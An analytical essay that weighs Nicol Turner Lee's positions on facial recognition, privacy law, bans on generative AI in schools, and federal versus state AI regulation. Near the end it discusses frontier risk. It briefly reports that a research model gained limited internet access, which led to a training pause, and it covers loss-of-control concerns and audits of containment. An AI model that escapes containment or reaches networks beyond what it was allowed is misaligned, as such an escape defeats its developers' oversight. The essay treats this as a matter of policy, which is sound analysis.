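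Turner Lee wants a national standard for police use of facial recognition, and some of her proposals go further than the committee's. She suggests that the law could prohibit the technology in investigations of low-level or nonviolent offenses. Public defenders would get access to it so they could look for evidence that clears their clients. She also proposes a fund to compensate people it misidentifies. Bertram Lee of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, took a harder line in *Statement of Bertram Lee, Counsel for Media and Technology*, arguing that expanding such surveillance makes communities of color less safe.

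Her limit on nonviolent offenses would probably have prevented the searches in three of her six cases, which concerned stolen watches, stolen purses and a damaged phone. Police would also lose leads in other thefts. The limit would not have helped Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for robbery when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the footage was not. It also would not have helped Alonzo Sawyer, who spent nine days in custody for an assault near Baltimore. Police later identified another suspect who was seven inches shorter and 20 years younger.

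Those two cases show the need for a rule against arresting anyone on a facial recognition match alone. Turner Lee criticizes such arrests but does not recommend that rule, though it would be an obvious part of the national standard she wants.

### Privacy as a civil rights measure

Civil rights law usually applies to a decision, such as a refused loan, while privacy law can restrict the data used to make it, including proxies for race such as postal codes. A phone's location history can also reveal its owner's religion or health.

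Turner Lee and Chin show how the same data reach the police. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location records. Federal agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement, instead bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Immigration authorities used the data to find people they might arrest or deport.

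The Brookings paper calls for a federal law that would let people see and delete the data companies hold on them. Companies could collect only what they need for their original purpose, and would have to audit their algorithms for disparate impact. The paper uses Clearview AI, which sells police access to photographs taken from the internet, to show why state laws are not enough. In 2022 Clearview let Californians delete their images and let people in Illinois opt out of search results, but offered neither choice in the other 48 states. It had about 10 billion images then and now claims more than 70 billion.

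A privacy law for companies would not restrict the government's own databases. The photograph that led police to Nijeer Parks came from his driver's license, so such a law would not have prevented his arrest. Turner Lee and Chin acknowledge that the effect on policing would be indirect.

Strict limits on data could also obstruct the bias testing Turner Lee wants, so a law with such limits would need an exception much like the safe harbor she proposed in 2019.

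Turner Lee had already worked on a compromise bill. *Bridging the Gaps* (Kerry, Morris et al., 2020), a Brookings report she co-wrote with Cameron Kerry, John Morris and Chin, tried to resolve the disputes that had stalled privacy legislation in Congress. These included whether federal law should override state law, known as preemption, and whether individuals could sue. Republicans had offered a bill with no right to sue and Democrats one with a broad right, so the report proposed allowing lawsuits when misuse of data causes specific kinds of injury, as Kerry explained in The Hill. Its recommendations also included civil rights protections for personal information, according to Brookings' *Preemption*.

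Congress came closest in July 2022, when a House committee voted 53 to 2, with strong support from both parties, for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The bill would have barred companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate by race, sex, religion or disability, with an exception for companies testing themselves for unlawful discrimination. The full House never voted on it. The first draft of its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, also had a civil rights section, but the drafters removed it in June 2024. The committee then canceled its vote on the bill, which did not become law.

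### Generative AI in schools

Turner Lee takes her firmest position on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Friedler and Turner Lee (2025) argue in *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI* that schools should immediately stop students from using it for essays, homework, studying and coding. The ban would last until researchers know how the technology affects learning and until schools can protect children's privacy and wellbeing. Classes about AI would be exempt.

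The authors argue that students learn to think by writing essays and solving problems themselves. Friedler, a computer science professor at Haverford College, describes third-year students who had relied on AI coding tools in introductory courses and then did not know how to begin harder assignments. This is a teacher's observation, with no comparison group. The authors admit that they do not know whether every use of generative AI hurts learning, so they argue, as a precaution, that schools should not adopt it widely until someone has shown that it is safe and useful.

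*America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that New York City and Los Angeles adopted versions of this policy in September 2026. New York City banned student use of AI through eighth grade and gave high school students a limited set of approved tools. Los Angeles suspended generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students for a year. Both districts had blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and softened their positions within months.

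Public opinion seems to have driven the change more than research did. Vital City's *What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like* points out that no important study of AI and learning appeared between New York's more permissive draft in March and its restrictions in September. In an NPR/Ipsos poll reported in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work. The poll measures teachers' beliefs, which may differ from what students learn. Turner Lee's own institution, Brookings, published a milder view in *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach* (2026), which also favors slowing down but would let schools keep tools they have vetted.

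A ban is consistent with Turner Lee's earlier work for wider internet access, since a family can use the internet to find a job or reach a doctor without a chatbot in the classroom. She and Friedler argue that AI companies misuse the word "equity" when they apply it to giving their products to working-class students. They want poorer students to have the same protection from harmful technology as richer ones, and note that upper-class schools in Silicon Valley restricted cellphones long before other schools did.

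Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. In *Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, Klein (2026) reports that Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, doubts schools can switch generative AI off completely. Students with a laptop at home can also keep using it after class, while those whose only device belongs to the school, like many of the children Turner Lee met in Marion, may lose access altogether. A ban like the one in Los Angeles could therefore widen the gap between richer and poorer students if AI helps them learn, or protect only the poorer students if it harms learning.

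Turner Lee also applies a stricter standard to schools than to the police. She would ban generative AI from most schoolwork because its effects are uncertain. She told the Commission on Civil Rights that facial recognition had no scientific basis as a reliable forensic tool, yet she would still let police use it under rules. A wrongful arrest is at least as serious as a badly learned lesson. She could argue that students can learn without AI, while detectives may have no other lead in some violent crimes. She does not make that argument in either work.

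## Civil rights and frontier risk in federal AI policy

Congress has passed few laws on AI, so presidents have made most federal AI policy since 2022. Turner Lee has pressed for enforceable protections against discrimination. By 2025 this had drawn her into an argument over how much the government should worry about frontier risk.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

President Biden's science and technology office issued the nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Under its five principles, automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's data. Organizations that use such a system should tell people so and explain its decisions, and people should be able to turn to a human instead.

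Turner Lee moderated a discussion of the document that December (Brookings, *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, transcript, 2022). Sorelle Friedler, then a White House official and later Turner Lee's co-author on AI in schools, gave the opening remarks. Brookings' commentary on the event, *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House’s blueprint*, praised the principles but objected that nobody could enforce them. It argued that companies that profit from keeping their systems opaque were unlikely to regulate themselves well. It also reported that at least five federal agencies had adopted guidelines for their own use of AI, but that progress varied, partly because some had too few staff.

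The commentary called the exemption for law enforcement, which covered airport security and border officers, perhaps the greatest limitation. This fits Turner Lee's work on facial recognition. But extending a voluntary document to police would have done little for Robert Williams, because Detroit officers could have ignored it. The other recommendations were stronger. They included separate rules for sectors such as housing and health care, a White House commission to examine whether old civil rights laws work online, and legislation, as possibly the only way to make the rights enforceable.

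### Biden's executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, gave more than 50 federal agencies over 100 tasks. Many of these concerned discrimination, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI. To address frontier risk, the order also required companies developing the most powerful models to report them to the Commerce Department and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, more than models of the time had used.

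Republicans who objected to the order held a hearing on March 21, 2024. The transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2024), shows that Turner Lee was the only one of four witnesses to defend it. She called the order "preparation toward a more responsible, inclusive AI ecosystem". Her written statement, *How the White House Executive Order on AI* (Turner Lee, 2024), traced the order back through safety commitments that seven AI companies made in July 2023, a risk management framework that NIST published that January, and the Blueprint.

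That history is an answer to the complaint that the White House acted hastily, but the main objection was legal. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents secure supplies for national defense. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technology, pointed out that the country had no shortage of AI and that the order would produce only documents about it. Twenty state attorneys general had also challenged the use of the act. Turner Lee replied that Biden had used it because Congress had failed to legislate. Congress's inaction explains why Biden acted but, as Representative William Timmons argued, it did not give him the authority.

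Turner Lee made a better case for the policy itself. When the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, asked whether developers should have to give the government their test data, only Turner Lee said yes, "especially in high stakes". She was also the only witness who trusted the Commerce Department to keep such data from foreign adversaries. She gave no reason for her confidence, though Mace had just reminded the witnesses that hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email.

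Turner Lee also spoke favorably of the order's civil rights provisions. When Representative Ayanna Pressley asked whether the order's steps were sufficient to deal with biased AI, Turner Lee said she wholeheartedly agreed. But a later president could cancel those steps, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

### The Action Plan and her 2025 testimony

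Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "try-first" culture in American industry, faster permits for data centers and more training in AI skills. In written testimony to the same House subcommittee on September 17, 2025, Turner Lee called the plan a "starting line" for combining innovation with regulation. She was blunter in person, saying that making competition with China the main goal would push consumer protection aside, according to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025).

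She also responded to the administration's complaint in the plan that distrust was slowing the adoption of AI. She argued that people need strong legal protection before they will trust it. This is plausible, but she cited no evidence that regulation increases adoption.

Her main example of present harm was a tool that helps screen reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. She described the tool as licensed, although her 2019 paper had said that the county owned it. The tool disproportionately flagged Black families for mandatory investigation, and social workers disagreed with its risk ratings about a third of the time. The disagreements show that the social workers were willing to overrule the program, which human oversight requires, but not who was right. The higher share of Black families flagged does not prove bias either, because the families may have differed in relevant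 ways.

Turner Lee knew that people often defer to machines, so she asked for disclosure and independent audits as well as human oversight of automated decisions. An auditor could find a pattern across many families that a social worker, who sees one case at a time, might miss.

Turner Lee also asked Congress to give the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enough money and expert staff to enforce these rules. She cited the commission's new inquiry into AI companions and its earlier cases against companies that made deceptive claims about AI. She also praised the Take It Down Act, a bipartisan law that requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

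Turner Lee also wrote in her testimony that first- or second-generation immigrants had founded or co-founded 77% of the top US AI companies, and that 42% had a founder who first came to the US as an international student. Meanwhile, the administration was revoking visas and had cut more than $1 billion in research funding, and Spain and other European countries were courting the affected students and scientists. She argued that the cuts would also make it harder to design AI that works for everyone, because models often do worse with languages other than English.

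These figures support her case for immigration better than her case for diverse design teams, because a company with an immigrant founder can still build a biased hiring program. When Representative John McGuire asked whether hiring should be colorblind, she said the country should have the best people but needed to open the doors to talent in every community.

### Her doubts about artificial general intelligence

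Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or surpasses human abilities in all areas. Turner Lee acknowledged that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI expected it within a few years. But she also cited outside researchers who doubted that it was near, and a survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three quarters of respondents did not think current methods were likely to produce AGI. She added that companies define the term differently and that AGI's benefits are unclear, while smaller, specialized models already have many uses.

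Turner Lee concluded that the race toward AGI should not distract the government from the harms of existing systems. At the hearing, she said she was skeptical of both AGI and existential threats "for the foreseeable future" because "we just do not know enough".

However, she acknowledged frontier risk, warning in her written testimony that AI designed to operate more autonomously could introduce "greater and/or unique risks". She told Congress to monitor the unknowns and recommended privacy protection, respect for civil rights, transparency and continued audits of the underlying models. She proposes much the same remedies for biased lending, and she did not explain how they would keep an autonomous system under control.

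### Three other approaches

Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, told the 2025 hearing that too much law was the greater danger. Her association represents more than 1,200 companies, over 80% of them startups or small and medium-sized businesses. She said state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, and small companies could not afford the lawyers to keep up. She wanted a 10-year pause on enforcing state and local AI laws while Congress wrote a single national framework. The framework would focus on the riskiest uses, override state law and shield companies that complied from liability.

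Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had made a similar case in 2024. He wanted Congress to build on existing agencies' powers in each sector and to stop treating AI as "guilty until proven innocent". When Representative Eric Burlison asked Fabrizio which specific rules she wanted, she offered to get back to him. Her plan would have required states to stop enforcing their laws before anyone knew what would replace them.

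Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, put frontier risk first. He expected AI to become capable of building its own successors before 2030. He worried most that people would lose control of the systems themselves or of the spread of dangerous abilities as powerful models became cheap. He wanted the government to monitor the most advanced models in real time and to fund research on understanding and controlling them, which he said companies were underfunding. He also wanted tighter limits on AI chip exports to China.

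A third approach handles discrimination and frontier risk in one system. In its framework, NIST lists safety, security, privacy and fairness together as characteristics of trustworthy AI, and tells organizations to test for all of them throughout a system's life. The companies' 2023 commitments also combined tests for biological and cybersecurity risks with attention to broader effects on society. Both the framework and the commitments were voluntary, and Biden's order came closest to giving the combined approach legal force.

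### How soon will dangerous capabilities arrive?

Turner Lee's appeal to expert doubt was stronger in September 2025 than it is now. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can reason its way through unfamiliar environments. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Eight months later, in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That is a fast improvement, though one test cannot establish general intelligence.

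Hammond's forecast has been more accurate. He told the hearing that within 8 to 14 months, AI agents would complete tasks that take a person a full workday if current trends continued. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Forecasts of AGI vary widely. Shane Legg, who co-founded and helps run Google DeepMind, a company trying to build AGI, gave a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Outside experts polled in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for a more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That figure, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), assumes the milestone comes this century. Some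 experts therefore still share Turner Lee's doubts.

The date of AGI is a poor guide to danger because a company can lose some control of a system well before anyone agrees to call it AGI. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the pause and new controls that keep frontier training off the live internet. The survey Turner Lee cited did not address loss of control, since it asked whether current methods would lead to AGI.

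Turner Lee's main conclusion and almost everything she asked Congress to do would still make sense if her forecast that AGI is far off were wrong. A biased program harms a loan applicant whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2050, and faster progress could lead to machines making more such decisions.

What she left out matters if dangerous capabilities are close, because the government would also need to know what companies are training and whether they can contain it. Telling borrowers that an algorithm scored them would not provide that information. Her stated reason for skepticism is also at least as good a reason for caution. In schools, she treats uncertainty as a reason to stop using generative AI until someone has shown that it is safe. By the same standard, developers of the most powerful models would have to show that they can control them.

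### Do the two agendas compete?

The hearings suggest that frontier risk and rivalry with China can crowd out discussion of discrimination in Congress. In 2024 the Republican members spent much of their time on the Defense Production Act, and Turner Lee reminded them that the executive order also covered workers, research and consumers. Because the order combined both agendas, an attack aimed mainly at its rules for powerful models also threatened its civil rights provisions. In 2025 Mace spent her first round of questions on state regulation, energy and the prospect of AI that improves itself, and asked Turner Lee none of them.

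Two hearings are limited evidence, and members of Congress choose questions for many reasons. Brookings has covered both subjects. In September 2026, Darrell West hosted a podcast episode on existential risk, *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026). In November, Turner Lee hosted Vilas Dhar for a discussion of inclusive AI and how to fund it, *Who decides the future of AI?* (2026).

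Both agendas need auditors who are independent of the company they examine, and a law that lets those auditors see internal records. But a bias audit examines decisions about people, often after a program is in use, while a frontier-risk audit tests what a model can do and whether the developer can contain it, preferably before release.

Incident reporting would be less useful against discrimination. A developer can notice that a model has reached the internet and report it within hours, but a biased hiring program may produce no obvious incident. Regulators would therefore need regular data on the program's results as well as reports of failures.

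The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one test of this overlap. Trump and AI companies signed these voluntary commitments on September 29, 2026, and his administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

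Turner Lee called for outside audits, among other things, in 2025. But the accord is voluntary, a weakness her center also found in the Blueprint. It also covers companies that develop AI or supply its chips, while lenders, employers and county agencies make many of the decisions she worries about. Even a strict audit of OpenAI would not show how a bank uses OpenAI's model to judge borrowers.

### Should states act alone?

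Turner Lee's view of state law has shifted. In March 2024 she urged Congress to act "instead of having a patchwork of state laws". Eighteen months later she said it would be premature for the federal government to adopt a national policy that limits states' rights. Burlison moved the other way: in 2024 he suggested that states could serve as experiments in a field the country knew little about, and in 2025 he agreed with Fabrizio that differing state privacy laws were confusing.

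The change in Washington probably explains much of her shift. In 2024 she could hope that Congress would build on Biden's order, but by 2025 the order was gone and federal agencies were retreating. In July 2025 the Senate removed a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Later that month the Action Plan proposed withholding AI funds from states with "burdensome AI regulations". Turner Lee warned that this vague phrase could deter states from protecting consumers.

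She had evidence that states were using their powers. By her count, 38 states had together enacted more than 100 AI measures since January 2025. More than 40 attorneys general from both parties had told AI companies that they would use existing law against chatbots that exploit children. Fabrizio's figure of a thousand bills overstates the burden, because companies only have to obey the ones that pass. But 100 measures can still conflict, and a startup that sells nationwide has to check them all.

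A federal minimum that states could exceed would fit most of what Turner Lee said at both hearings. It would give people in every state some protection and still let states try stronger rules. Fabrizio's members would not get the single rulebook they want, but the differences between states with weak and strong laws would shrink. Turner Lee's support for a national privacy standard, which she called "way overdue" in 2025, is consistent with this approach.

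The case for leaving frontier risk to the states is much weaker. A state attorney general can sue over a voice-cloning scam once victims come forward, but a model trained in one state can cause damage in all of them. Few states could match the federal government's intelligence agencies or its ability to monitor models in development, which Hammond wanted it to do. Turner Lee's examples of successful state action all concern consumer protection rather than control of frontier models.
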